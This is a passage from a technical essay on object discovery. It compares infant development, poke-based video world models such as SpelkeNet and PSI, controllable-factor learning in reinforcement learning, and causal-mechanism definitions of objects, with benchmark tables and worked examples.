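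This is a correlation, and a more mature infant might be better at both exploring and seeing. To test the effect of experience directly, Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds "sticky mittens", which used Velcro to let them pick up toys before they could grasp. These infants later explored objects more than infants without the practice, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell objects apart. The effect is also in some doubt, because Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and Yu Guan found that infants who practised with non-sticky mittens improved their reaching at least as much as those who used sticky ones.

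### Replacing the push with a prediction

If infants can find objects by watching, a program might too, and then apply what it has learned to still images. The earliest relevant models are counterfactual world models, which learn from pairs of video frames. The network receives all of the first frame and a few patches of the second, and has to fill in the rest of the second. To do this well, it must take the appearance of things from the first frame and work out from the patches how they have moved.

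To find an object in a still picture, a program copies one patch, such as part of a cup's handle, to a slightly different place in an otherwise blank second frame. The network fills in the rest of the frame. Because handles in the training videos seldom moved without their cups, the completed picture should show the whole cup shifted. Another program then measures how far each pixel has moved (the optical flow), and the pixels that moved make up the object. The method is called "counterfactual" because the second frame shows something that never happened.

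Venkatesh and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The copied patch often looks wrong in its new place, because a real cup moved there would catch the light differently or pass behind something. The network also makes only one prediction. If somebody's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it, and the network predicts a blurred average of the two. The blur can spread across neighbouring objects and merge them.

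SpelkeNet, which they introduced in July 2025, is meant to correct both faults. It specifies a poke as motion instead of as a copied patch, and it can generate many different outcomes.

1. The researchers trained a network of 7 billion parameters on about 7,000 hours of video, a mixture of internet clips and research collections. Another program had already computed the optical flow between frames. The network learned to predict the flow at each place in a picture from the picture itself and from whatever flow it had already received. Nobody told it where the objects were.
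2. Given a new still picture, the network assigns a probability to every possible motion at every location. Adding up the probabilities of all motions longer than a set length gives the chance that the location moves at all. The result is a motion-affordance map, which should be high on a cup and low on a wall.
3. The program chooses a location where the map is high and adds a short motion there, such as a shift to the right. This is the virtual poke.
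4. The network predicts how everything else would move. Averaging the possible motions at a location, weighted by their probabilities, gives its expected displacement. For instance, a 0.7 chance of moving 10 pixels and a 0.3 chance of staying still give an expected displacement of 7 pixels.
5. The program repeats this for several directions of poke. Each time, it takes the dot product of the poke and the expected displacement, which is large and positive when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. It then averages the results for each location.
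6. An automatic rule, Otsu's method, picks the cut-off that best divides these averages into a high group and a low group. The high group is the segment.

In the tests, each object was poked in eight directions, and the network made three predictions for each direction. It predicted motion one location at a time, so that the predicted motion of a forearm, for example, could depend on the motion already predicted for the hand.

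The averaging in step 5 cancels out the motion of things that would have moved anyway. Suppose the picture shows a cup with a car passing behind it, and the program pokes the cup one unit right, left, up and down in turn. Another point on the cup moves 0.9 units in the direction of each poke, so each dot product is 0.9 and so is the average. The network predicts that the car will move one unit right whichever way the cup is poked. The car's dot products are therefore 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average to zero. With only the first poke, the car would have scored 1, higher than the 0.9 for the point on the cup.

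The dot product is a narrower test than the definition of a co-moving unit. If a poke at the rim sets a plate spinning, the far edge moves in the opposite direction and gets a negative score. The method therefore works best when the predicted motion is mostly a shift.

As described so far, the program needs someone to point at an object. To find all the objects in a picture, it pokes many promising locations and records how each pixel moves in response to each poke. A clustering procedure then groups pixels with similar responses, since they probably belong together. On a laid table, this should group a plate with the food on it and put a napkin resting on the plate in a separate group.

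### How well virtual pokes find objects

Venkatesh and colleagues tested SpelkeNet on SpelkeBench, their hand-filtered set of pictures. When a method received a point on each object, the main score was the average overlap between its outline and the labelled one. SpelkeNet scored 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM2, a version of Segment Anything trained on outlines drawn by people, and 0.48 for the counterfactual world model.

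Without the points, the comparison is less clear. SAM2 had higher recall than SpelkeNet, meaning it found a larger share of the labelled objects. But its precision, the share of its outlines that matched a labelled object, was just over one in ten. The F1 score combines recall and precision and is low if either is low.

*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same research group, describes PSI, a model that uses the same kind of virtual poke and gets the same scores as SpelkeNet. The paper adds the Flow Poke Transformer, which also predicts motion from a poke, to the comparison. The table also includes CutLER and ProMerge, which group regions by the features of a network trained on unlabelled pictures.

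| Method | Overlap when given a point | Recall without points | Precision without points | F1 without points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Counterfactual world model | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| CutLER | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ProMerge | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Flow Poke Transformer | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| SpelkeNet and PSI | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

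When given a point, SpelkeNet has a small but statistically significant lead over SAM2 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08). Its lead over ProMerge in F1 is not significant (p = 0.082). SpelkeNet's advantage shrinks without points, which Venkatesh and colleagues attribute to badly placed pokes and the clustering procedure.

Varying the poke also improved PSI's results. With one poke and one prediction, the overlap was 0.59, below SAM2's score. Eight predictions for the same poke raised it to 0.64, and eight different pokes raised it to about 0.68.

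A version of PSI that specified pokes with copied patches instead of flow scored 0.58, so roughly half of PSI's improvement over the counterfactual world model seems to come from poking with motion.

All these scores measure agreement with human judgement. Nobody pushed the objects in the pictures to see what moved, and the researchers who designed the models also decided what the outlines should show. About 50 of the pictures come from OpenX, a collection of robot recordings that also supplied some of the training video, so a few of the scenes may have been familiar to the models. SAM2 had also been trained for a different task, outlining whatever looks distinct. The results suggest that a network trained to predict motion, without any outlines, can match people's sense of what would move together about as well as one trained on a great many outlines.

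### Whose pushes the model learned from

These models learned without physical contact with objects, yet they sensibly predict what else would move if a given thing moved. They also predict, usually correctly, that anything standing on a poked object will move with it. One interpretation is that watching is enough, and that interaction is only a quick way for a robot to collect data.

The strongest support for this reading comes from a model trained on much less video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of recordings from cameras worn on the heads of 34 young children. Like a counterfactual world model, it learned to complete the second of two frames. On SpelkeBench it rivalled Mask2Former, a standard program trained on human-drawn outlines, and did slightly worse than SAM2. A network trained on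 132 hours from a single child performed similarly on most tasks. Object segmentation also developed slowly, taking 70 per cent of the training to reach four-fifths of its eventual improvement, compared with 5 per cent for judging which of two points was further away.

This network is in much the same position as the kitten in the basket. Its input is what an active child sees, but it doesn't control where the child goes or what the child picks up, and it receives no record of the child's intentions or muscle commands. It still learned to find objects. This counts against using Held and Hein's kittens to argue that finding objects requires action, though it doesn't contradict their findings, because they tested guided movement, which the network cannot perform.

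The other reading is that a network trained on video of people and robots handling objects has watched a vast number of interventions, although it made none of them. A child's day consists largely of picking things up, dropping them and taking them apart, and the camera records the results. The video used for SpelkeNet and PSI showed even more handling of objects. It included Something-Something, a collection of short clips in which people do things to everyday objects, and the robot recordings in OpenX. Venkatesh and colleagues report that, for the internet clips, they searched for sports, physical activities and product reviews, discarded videos with too little motion, and favoured those that matched words such as "action".

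There is some evidence that the networks use this. Aw and colleagues tested theirs on 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand moved one or two objects on a table. The network received the first picture and the hand's later position and had to predict the rest. Its prediction was nearly always closer to the true outcome than to the original picture, including when one object pushed another and when the second object stood apart and should have stayed still. This is a lenient standard, since even a poor prediction can be closer to the outcome than to the original. Inside the network, they found several components that consistently followed the hand while predicting the object's motion, a cue that a film of blowing leaves would not contain.

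The second reading seems to me too strong only if it requires the pushes to come from an agent, since a falling branch can separate two things as well as a hand can. But it explains why the first reading works and where a virtual poke should fail. The poke supplies a motion at one point, and the network predicts what usually accompanies that motion, which is P(jug moves | cup moves), not P(jug moves | do(cup moves)). Suppose the training clips most like a cup and a jug on a tray include ten in which the cup moved. In seven, somebody lifted the cup alone, and in three, somebody carried the whole tray. The network should give the jug a 0.3 chance of moving with the cup, and the program will probably treat them as separate objects. If the proportions were reversed, the chance would be 0.7, and the program might well treat them as one object. In both cases, a real push on the cup would leave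 the jug where it was.

The researchers have already dealt with one confounder of this kind, a panning camera, which acts like a tray under the whole scene. SpelkeNet avoids this problem because its training data often recorded how the camera had moved, so the program can specify a still camera. Aw and colleagues achieve the same effect by fixing the corners of the second frame. They note that animals get information about their own movement from their sense of balance and from copies of their motor commands, which is the second benefit Bohg and colleagues describe. Neither network has a comparable signal for whether a tray is moving. Aw and colleagues call their procedure "approximate causal inference", and the approximation could be poor in the case of the tray.

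Weight is harder still. Aw and colleagues left it out of their test because a hand that pushes an object a given distance moves it that far whatever its weight. Networks trained to predict may not pick up mass automatically. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes attempts to read an object's mass from the internal states of six versions of a predictive model at moments of contact. The readings explained none of the variation in mass for three versions, and between 20 and 26 per cent for the other three.

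To decide between the readings, one could train two networks on equal amounts of video, one set with every clip of people handling objects removed, and compare the objects they detect. If the second reading is right, the network trained without those clips should do much worse on cups, and perhaps no worse on clouds or cars.

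## Controllable factors: what reinforcement learning agents separate by acting

The robots and networks in the earlier experiments divide a picture into regions that each move as a unit. Some reinforcement learning researchers have instead trained agents to separate controllable factors, the features of a scene that an agent can change one at a time. A controllable factor need not correspond to a region of a picture. For example, the brightness of a room is a controllable factor for an agent that can adjust a dimmer.

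One object usually has several factors, so a program that has found the factors in a scene still has to work out which of them belong to the same object. If an agent can slide a mug without turning it, and turn it without sliding it, the mug's position and orientation are separate factors. If the agent can also push the mug sideways and away from itself separately, position counts as two factors, for a total of three. If the mug sat in a curved groove that turned it as it slid, position and orientation would be a single factor.

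### Rewarding a policy for changing one feature

*Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn factors from raw pictures. The method starts with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each picture s into a short list of numbers, the features f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one.

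This makes the features describe the picture, but it gives no single feature a clear meaning. If a reversible function scrambled the features and the decoder unscrambled them, the rebuilt pictures would be just as good. For a square that moves around the picture, one feature might be the sum of its horizontal and vertical coordinates and another their difference.

To remove this freedom, Bengio and colleagues pair each feature with its own policy, and reward the pair when the policy changes that feature and no other. They measure this by selectivity:

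sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ]

Here s′ is the picture after action a, the sum runs over all features, and E averages over the action's possible results. Selectivity is the share of the total feature change that occurs in feature k.

Suppose an action changes three features by 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The changes add up to 1.0, so the action's selectivity is 0.9 for the first feature, 0.1 for the second and 0 for the third. The 2017 paper uses the logarithm of selectivity as the reward, which is −0.11 for the first feature, −2.30 for the second and negative infinity for the third. The highest possible reward is 0, when all the change falls on one feature. Training therefore steers the first feature's policy towards this action and the other two policies away from it.

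Selectivity undoes the scrambling because training also adjusts the encoder. If the agent moves the square one unit to the right and the features are its horizontal and vertical coordinates, only one feature changes, and the selectivity is 1. If the features are the sum and difference of the coordinates, both change equally and the selectivity is 0.5, so the encoder scores higher with separate coordinates. If the agent could only move the square diagonally, the sum and difference would score 1 and the separate coordinates would score 0.5.

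Selectivity does not depend on the absolute size of changes. Changes of 0.0009, 0.0001 and 0 get the same scores as 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so selectivity alone does not lead an agent to prefer a factor that matters over one that hardly shows. The autoencoder partly compensates for this because its features must account for most of the variation in the pictures.

### The early experiments

In the simplest test, the agent moved a small square up, down, left or right on a grid. After training with selectivity, two of the four features tracked the square's horizontal position and the other two its vertical position, although the agent never received either number. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilt the pictures equally well but mixed the coordinates together. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a follow-up from some of the same researchers, reports that the method still worked when up to half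 of the agent's actions failed or were replaced by random ones.

The follow-up also describes a grid in which the agent could move each of two handwritten digits, one odd and one even, in four directions. This time the researchers dropped the autoencoder's reconstruction objective and trained on selectivity alone. Learning was slower, but each of the four coordinates had at least one feature that tracked it almost exactly.

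In a third experiment, the agent was a red circle in MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games. The researchers gave it a second "up" action and an action that moved it diagonally down and left. The program treated both "up" actions as changing the same factor, and it created no separate factor for the diagonal move because "down" and "left" already accounted for it. So the number of factors doesn't have to equal the number of actions.

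*Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to policies that last several steps. Its version of selectivity gives a lower bound on mutual information, which here measures how much can be learned from the result about which factor the agent set out to change. Raising selectivity therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of that information.

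Training was unstable, however. The program often found fewer factors than existed, and its policies tended to settle on a single action. Thomas and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they required strict independence. Their scenes were also easy, since the agent's actions caused nearly every change. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that the method cannot account for changes that happen without the agent or that other agents cause.

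### Why watching leaves the factors undetermined

The scrambling problem affects any method that learns only from pictures. Suppose two beads slide on separate wires, and their positions x and y vary independently with the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution centered on zero. Then u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution, because the joint probability of x and y depends only on x² + y², which equals u² + v². A program that describes the scene by u and v fits the pictures exactly as well as one that uses x and y, however many pictures it gets.

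The same problem arises with other distributions if the encoder can apply nonlinear transformations. It can transform any two independent, continuous quantities so that each follows a normal distribution, mix them as above, and then reverse the transformation. Francesco Locatello and colleagues' 2019 paper is the usual reference for the general result that separating such factors, known as disentanglement, is impossible without suitable built-in assumptions.

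Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, likewise state that observation alone cannot yield causal variables and the causal model that links them. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can recover both from pairs of pictures taken before and after random interventions, even if nobody records what each intervention changed. If somebody slides only the first bead, x changes and y does not, whereas u and v both change. The learner does not have to slide the bead itself, just as an observer can separate a cup from a jug when somebody else lifts the cup.

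Interventions remain useful once the variables are known. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, gave their program the variables, such as the states of several simulated dominoes, and used it to infer which ones affected which. With 1,800 interventions it recovered every causal direction, while the same number of extra observations left six links without a direction. When two variables rise and fall together, observation alone may not show which one causes the other, but changing one and checking what happens to the other can.

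### BISCUIT: two ways of behaving

In *BISCUIT*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) proved that a program can use an agent's actions to identify the variables behind a series of pictures, even without being told which variables each action affects. They assume that each variable behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the agent interacts with it. A ball, for example, either rolls on or gets knocked off course. For each variable, the program learns a binary switch that depends on both the agent's action and the previous state of the scene, because the same arm movement can hit the ball in one position and miss it in another.

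An interaction of this kind can be what causality researchers call a hard intervention, which sets the variable to a fixed value, or a soft one. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, define a soft intervention as one that changes how a variable depends on its causes. For example, a robot makes a hard intervention when it stops a rolling ball and a soft one when it only nudges the ball.

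The restriction to two ways of behaving rules out scrambled variables. Suppose the two beads have an average position of 0 when the agent leaves them alone and 1 when it acts on them.

| The agent acts on | x | y | u = (x + y)/√2 | v = (x − y)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bead | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second bead | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both beads | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

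A single binary switch can describe each true position because it has two possible averages, but no binary switch can describe the mixed variables u or v, because each has three.

The theorem requires each variable to have a distinct interaction pattern. If the agent always acts on two variables together, or always on exactly one of the two, their switches carry the same information and the theorem does not apply. With n actions, up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 variables can have distinct patterns. Four actions allow 16 patterns of on and off, which leaves seven after excluding "always" and "never" and counting each pattern and its reverse once. Lippe and colleagues state the same result as a minimum of ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 actions for K variables, so a thousand variables require at least 11 actions. An agent may need many more if the effect of an action depends on the state of the scene.

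The variables' behaviour must also vary enough, either when the agent acts or over time. With more than two variables, pushes that always shift them by the same amount may leave them mixed. When these conditions hold, the program will recover the true variables, though possibly in a different order or on a different scale.

The theorem also assumes that variables do not affect each other within a single time step. When a robot pushes a cup into a jug, this assumption holds if the camera records the cup moving before the jug does. It fails if the camera is slower and both have moved by the next frame.

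Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT on CausalWorld, a simulation in which a three-fingered robot touches and pushes objects. BISCUIT had to recover variables such as an object's position and friction. The score was R², which is 1 when a learned variable predicts the true one perfectly and 0 when it predicts no better than the average would. The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* reports 0.97 for BISCUIT and 0.28 to 0.32 for earlier methods. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot handled a microwave, a cabinet, a stove and an egg, BISCUIT scored 0.96 and the earlier methods 0.48 to 0.63.

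These scores show that BISCUIT can recover variables in scenes that broadly fit its assumptions. Calculating the scores also required the true variables, which were available in the simulations but which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, introduced Action-Controllable Factorization, which drops the restriction to two ways of behaving and instead compares what happens with and without an action. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another that changes the bulb between warm and cold light. The lamp also turns on or changes colour by itself, but rarely. Comparing what happens when somebody presses the power switch with what happens when nobody touches the lamp isolates the on-off factor, and the same comparison for the other switch isolates colour.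 The lamp also has a weight and a shape, but neither switch affects them, so the method does not try to separate them.

The comparison takes the form of a ratio. Let T(x′ | x, a) be the probability that picture x′ follows picture x after action a, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The method estimates

r = T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀)

If each factor changes independently given the current state, both probabilities are products with one term per factor. Factors that the action does not affect contribute the same term to the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The relation between factors and pixels cancels for the same reason.

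Suppose the lamp is off and set to cold light, and it comes on with probability 0.95 if somebody presses the power switch and 0.02 if nobody does. Suppose also that its colour changes by itself with probability 0.05, whether or not anyone presses the switch. The ratio compares the probability of an outcome with a press to its probability without one. If the lamp comes on and stays cold, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.95)/(0.02 × 0.95), or 47.5. If it comes on and turns warm, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.05)/(0.02 × 0.05), which is also 47.5, so the ratio depends on whether the lamp came on and not on its colour.

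In practice the program does not know these probabilities. It learns an encoder together with a set of scoring functions, one for each learned variable, which rate how plausible a new value is after a given action. It trains them on three main tasks:

1. Given the scene before and after, work out which action the agent took.
2. Given the scene before and the action, pick the true next scene out of a batch.
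3. For each action, tell its results apart from those of other actions, using the difference between its scores and the scores for doing nothing. This is the task that estimates the ratio.

### What the theorem assumes

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, the learned variables match the true factors one to one, up to order and smooth changes of scale.

- The relation between factors and pictures is smooth and reversible, the encoder is too, and the possible states form one connected space.
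- Every factor has some action whose effect on it differs enough from what would have happened anyway.
- The scoring functions correctly describe how each variable changes.
- The solution is sparse, meaning that for each action the difference from doing nothing shows up in at most one learned variable.

The proof compares how the ratio responds to small changes in the true factors and in the learned variables. Suppose an action affects one true factor and, by the sparsity condition, only one learned variable. That variable can depend only on that factor, because otherwise the ratio would respond to other factors too. Repeating this argument with an action on each factor matches every factor to a learned variable. Because the space is connected, the matching is the same everywhere, so a variable cannot stand for the lamp's power in some states and its colour in others.

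Sparsity matters in the two-bead example because an encoder that uses u and v can predict the pictures perfectly. When the agent moves the first bead, however, both variables differ from what they would have been otherwise. This breaks the sparsity condition, so the theorem excludes the encoder. But the theorem applies only if training reaches a sparse solution, and it does not guarantee that training will. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the third training task leads to a sparse solution, because the classifiers compete to capture what is distinctive about each action.

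Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, give some reason to be cautious about relying on sparsity. They simulated four objects, each of which passed the effect of a push on to the next, and added three irrelevant "nuisance" variables. Every object and nuisance had its own slot in the model from the start. During training, a hidden condition made the nuisances vary with the action, and the test reversed that relation. A sparse model, which could direct each action into only one slot, wrongly chose a nuisance in every test case.

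Resani and Shi also ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once without it. Training the model to predict the difference between the two runs did not help, because the model could let the action enter at the wrong slot and then pass its effect on to the right ones. When they also trained it on which slot responded first, it chose the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases. They changed another setting at the same time, so the new training signal may not account for all of the improvement. Real robots cannot repeat a moment exactly, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' method uses ordinary recorded actions instead of such pairs. Their method also has to learn its variables from pictures, whereas Resani and Shi supplied the variables in this experiment, so the result is not a direct test of the conjecture. It does show that a sparse solution can still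 be wrong when the model is trained on a comparison with doing nothing.

Resani and Shi also measured the slow-camera problem that affects BISCUIT. When the camera caught every stage of a spreading push, their model recovered almost exactly which object had moved which, with an F1 score of 0.999. When four stages passed between pictures, the score fell to 0.337, but the model could still identify the object the agent had pushed directly.

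### Taxis, rooms and keys

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested their method on small images of three grid worlds, with 150,000 recorded transitions in each. In Taxi, the agent drives a taxi that carries a passenger. In FourRooms, it moves through connected rooms. In DoorKey, it also has to pick up a key and open a door. To score a method, they matched each learned variable to a true factor and used R² to measure how well the variable predicted that factor. The diagonal score is the average R² over all the pairs, ideally 1. A second score, ideally close to 0, measures how much information each variable also contains about some other factor.

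The method outperformed the earlier methods it was compared with on all three. The Taxi result is notable because the passenger can move only with the taxi, so driving with the passenger aboard changes two factors at once, which does not fit the sparsity condition. Taxi and passenger resemble Spelke's horse and rider, which touch and move together. But the taxi can also drive empty, and those trips provide evidence that its position and the passenger's are different factors.

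The table shows the results on DoorKey, the hardest of the three, for the full method and for versions that each leave out one training task.

| Version | Diagonal score (ideally 1) | Overlap with other factors (ideally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without working out the action | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without picking the next scene | 0.199 | 0.103 |
| Without the comparison with doing nothing | 0.508 | 0.235 |

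A diagonal score of 0.565 is far from full recovery. The method's central idea is to compare acting with doing nothing, but leaving out this comparison lowered the score by only 0.057, less than the standard deviation of 0.077 between runs without it. With five runs of each version, the DoorKey results provide little evidence that the comparison produces the sparse solution the theorem needs. Picking out the next scene affected the score much more.

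### A fixed door and an agent that can turn

The method scored low on DoorKey partly because it did not recover the door's vertical position. The program places the door at random at the start of each episode, and the agent can open it but cannot move it. The ratio cannot help with this factor, because the door stays in the same place for the whole episode whether or not the agent acts.

The agent still has to know where the door is to open it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues reply that it can use this information without having a separate variable for it. That is reasonable if the aim is to open doors, but less so if the aim is to find out what the world contains. Action-Controllable Factorization is designed to find only factors that actions change, such as whether the door is open, so it missed the door's position. The pictures did contain this information, since an earlier method that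 also used the way variables depend on each other over time partly recovered it.

The number of factors also varies with what the agent can do. In a plain grid where the agent can step up, down, left or right, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues count two controllable factors, its horizontal and vertical position. In FourRooms the agent can also turn, so they count its heading as a third. Stepping forward then changes the horizontal position when the agent faces east and the vertical position when it faces north. All the earlier methods had difficulty with this dependence on heading, and one that assumed each action affects the same variables everywhere struggled to learn at all.

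The researchers set the number of learned variables by hand, at two for the plain grid and five for FourRooms, so the program did not discover these counts. The two environments also differ in more than the agent's abilities, because the agent in the plain grid has no heading. A cleaner test would use an agent that has a heading but cannot turn. Its actions would then have no effect on its heading, just as they have none on the door's position, and the method should find two factors.

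Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues accept that an agent cannot control some relevant variables in a single step, or at all. They suggest that an agent could refine its factors by gaining more control over its surroundings. For example, an agent that learned to lift doors off their hinges could make the doors' position a controllable factor.

### From factors to objects

None of these methods groups factors into objects. In the experiment with two handwritten digits, the program learned features for four coordinates, but its output didn't show which two belonged to the same digit. The researchers knew the pairing because they had built the scene. Do-JEPA avoids this problem in its tests with simulated objects by starting with one slot per object.

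Bengio and colleagues relate this to the binding problem in neuroscience, the question of how a brain represents several objects without mixing up their properties. Detectors for red, blue, circles and squares would all respond to a red circle beside a blue square, and in the same way to a red square beside a blue circle. If every scene contains the same two objects, one feature can always represent the circle's colour. When the number and kinds of objects vary, the agent needs a way to refer to the particular objects in the scene before it can specify which object's colour a feature describes. In 2017 they considered the binding problem mostly unsolved.

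*BISCUIT* provides some of what a grouping step would need. Slides on *BISCUIT* include interaction maps, which use a different colour for each variable to mark where in the picture the robot can affect it. A program could group variables whose marked areas coincide or touch. This might work for a microwave whose controls are on the front, but it would fail for a ceiling lamp whose switch is by the door.

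The program could instead group factors by where their effects appear. Changing either coordinate of a digit moves the same patch of pixels, so both coordinates would belong to that patch, as would the digit's colour if the agent could change it. The ceiling lamp would still be a problem, because turning it on brightens the whole room. The program would need to treat the patches that move as the objects and then assign the remaining factors to them. It would then be identifying objects as co-moving units and using controllable factors only to describe them.

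## Independent mechanisms: a definition of objects that names no agent

The agent in DoorKey could open the door but not move it, so a method that looks for controllable factors did not have to report the door's position. But the door could have been somewhere else while the key and the walls stayed where they were. Research on causality starts from such possibilities, whether or not any agent can bring them about.

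### One mechanism at a time

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which appeared earlier in the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017). The principle is that the process generating a system's variables consists of self-contained modules that neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. Each module, or mechanism, determines one variable from its direct causes. In a probabilistic model, the mechanism is the conditional distribution of that variable given those causes.

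Their example is a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. The joint distribution is the product P(A)P(T|A). The first factor describes where people build stations, and the second describes how temperature falls with altitude.

- Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. If Austria builds twenty new stations on mountain tops, P(A) changes and P(T|A) does not.
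- Knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. A list of station heights contains no clue to how fast air cools as it rises.

The same joint distribution also equals P(T)P(A|T), but the new stations would change both of those factors. Only the causal factorization has factors that change separately.

The second claim is harder to make exact because a mechanism is a rule, and the usual statistical measures of information apply only to quantities that vary. Schölkopf and colleagues instead use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their descriptions together saves no space over compressing them separately. No program can compute this length in general, so using the definition in practice requires a substitute.

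Schölkopf and colleagues apply this idea to objects in only a few lines of the paper, describing them as "constituents of scenes that in principle permit separate interventions." They add that a good representation of a scene should probably use objects as some of its building blocks, alongside lighting and viewing direction. "In principle" means that no particular agent has to be able to intervene, so the fixed door counts as an object. In a footnote, they say that an object can be represented as a single entity or as a composition of parts, but they do not say which to choose.

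### Why a cup and a table are two objects

Counting how often things occur together is an unreliable test of independence, because separate objects often appear together. Suppose that, of 100 photographs, 40 show a table, 30 show a cup and 27 show both. The probability of finding a table is 0.4 in a randomly chosen photograph but 0.9 in one that shows a cup. A program that grouped things that tend to occur together would therefore treat the cup and the table as one object.

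Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, use cups and tables to criticise earlier work that defined objects by statistical independence. People's habits make cups turn up on tables, but those habits don't affect how a cup, once it is there, produces its part of the image. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with a knife and fork. The earlier definition confuses variables with mechanisms. Altitude and temperature, for example, are strongly correlated although their mechanisms are independent.

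The test can also wrongly divide one object into several. Across all the mugs in a shop, colour may be statistically independent of size, yet each mug's colour and size belong to one object. The test also can't determine how many objects are in a single picture, because a single scene has no frequencies from which to measure independence.

### Four pixels and two lamps

Brady and colleagues replace the uncomputable definition with one about how a scene produces a picture. They describe the scene with slots, each a short list of numbers describing one object's properties, such as position, size and colour. A function f, the generator, turns all these numbers into pixel values. They assume f is smooth and reversible, so the picture determines the numbers.

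Their definitions use the Jacobian of f, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each number. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes when that number changes and the other numbers stay fixed. For example, a picture might have four pixels and show two small lamps. The first lamp has brightness a and lights pixels 1 and 2, and the second has brightness b and lights pixels 3 and 4.

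| Pixel | Value | Change per unit of a | Change per unit of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2a | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2b | 0 | 2 |

The generator is compositional if no pixel depends on more than one slot. Formally, let I_k be the set of pixels with a non-zero entry under slot k. Then I_k and I_j must share no pixels when k ≠ j. With one slot per lamp, the sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the condition holds. The sets may differ from scene to scene, since objects move.

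This doesn't stop a single slot from holding both lamps. If there were only one slot, no pixel could depend on two. The second condition, irreducibility, excludes this by means of rank, the largest number of rows one can pick from a table so that none of those picked is a combination of the rest. Here the rank tells how many separate numbers it takes to draw a group of pixels. A slot's mechanism is the part of the Jacobian for the pixels it affects. Two groups of pixels S₁ and S₂ have independent mechanisms if

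rank(S₁ and S₂ together) = rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

and a slot is irreducible if no way of dividing its pixels into two groups satisfies this equation.

For the first lamp, pixels 1 and 2 each have rank 1. Together they also have rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. Since 1 is less than 1 + 1, the two pixels are dependent and the lamp does not split. If one slot held both lamps, pixels 1 and 2 together would have rank 1, pixels 3 and 4 together would have rank 1, and all four together would have rank 2. The equation would hold, so that slot would contain two objects.

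On this account, the parts of an object share information that the parts of different objects do not. Brady and colleagues point out that the definition resembles common fate and the Spelke object when the shared information is position, and the Gestalt principle of similarity when it is colour or texture. A unit whose parts move together is therefore one kind of object under their definition, which can also include objects that never move.

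### What the theorem proves

The theorem assumes that the true generator is smooth, reversible, compositional and irreducible. A learner is given only pictures and learns a smooth, reversible encoding of them that uses as many numbers as the true description. If the learner's generator is also compositional, each of its slots must correspond to exactly one true object. The slots may be in a different order from the true objects, and the numbers within each slot may be expressed differently.

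The lamp example shows why. Suppose the learner's first slot draws pixels 1 and 3, and its second draws pixels 2 and 4. Each slot must then contain both a and b, which requires four numbers in total, but the learner has only two. If it spreads the information across the slots instead, some pixel will depend on both slots, so the learner's generator will not be compositional.

A learner could also use the scrambled numbers u = a + b and v = a − b, which reproduce every picture perfectly. But pixel 1 is then (u + v)/2, and the other three pixels also depend on both u and v, so the theorem excludes this encoding without the learner having to see anyone adjust a lamp. This is consistent with the general result that observation alone leaves factors undetermined, because the theorem adds assumptions about how scenes turn into pictures. The theorem also guarantees less than the results for controllable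 factors, since it separates one object from another but may leave an object's position and colour mixed within its slot.

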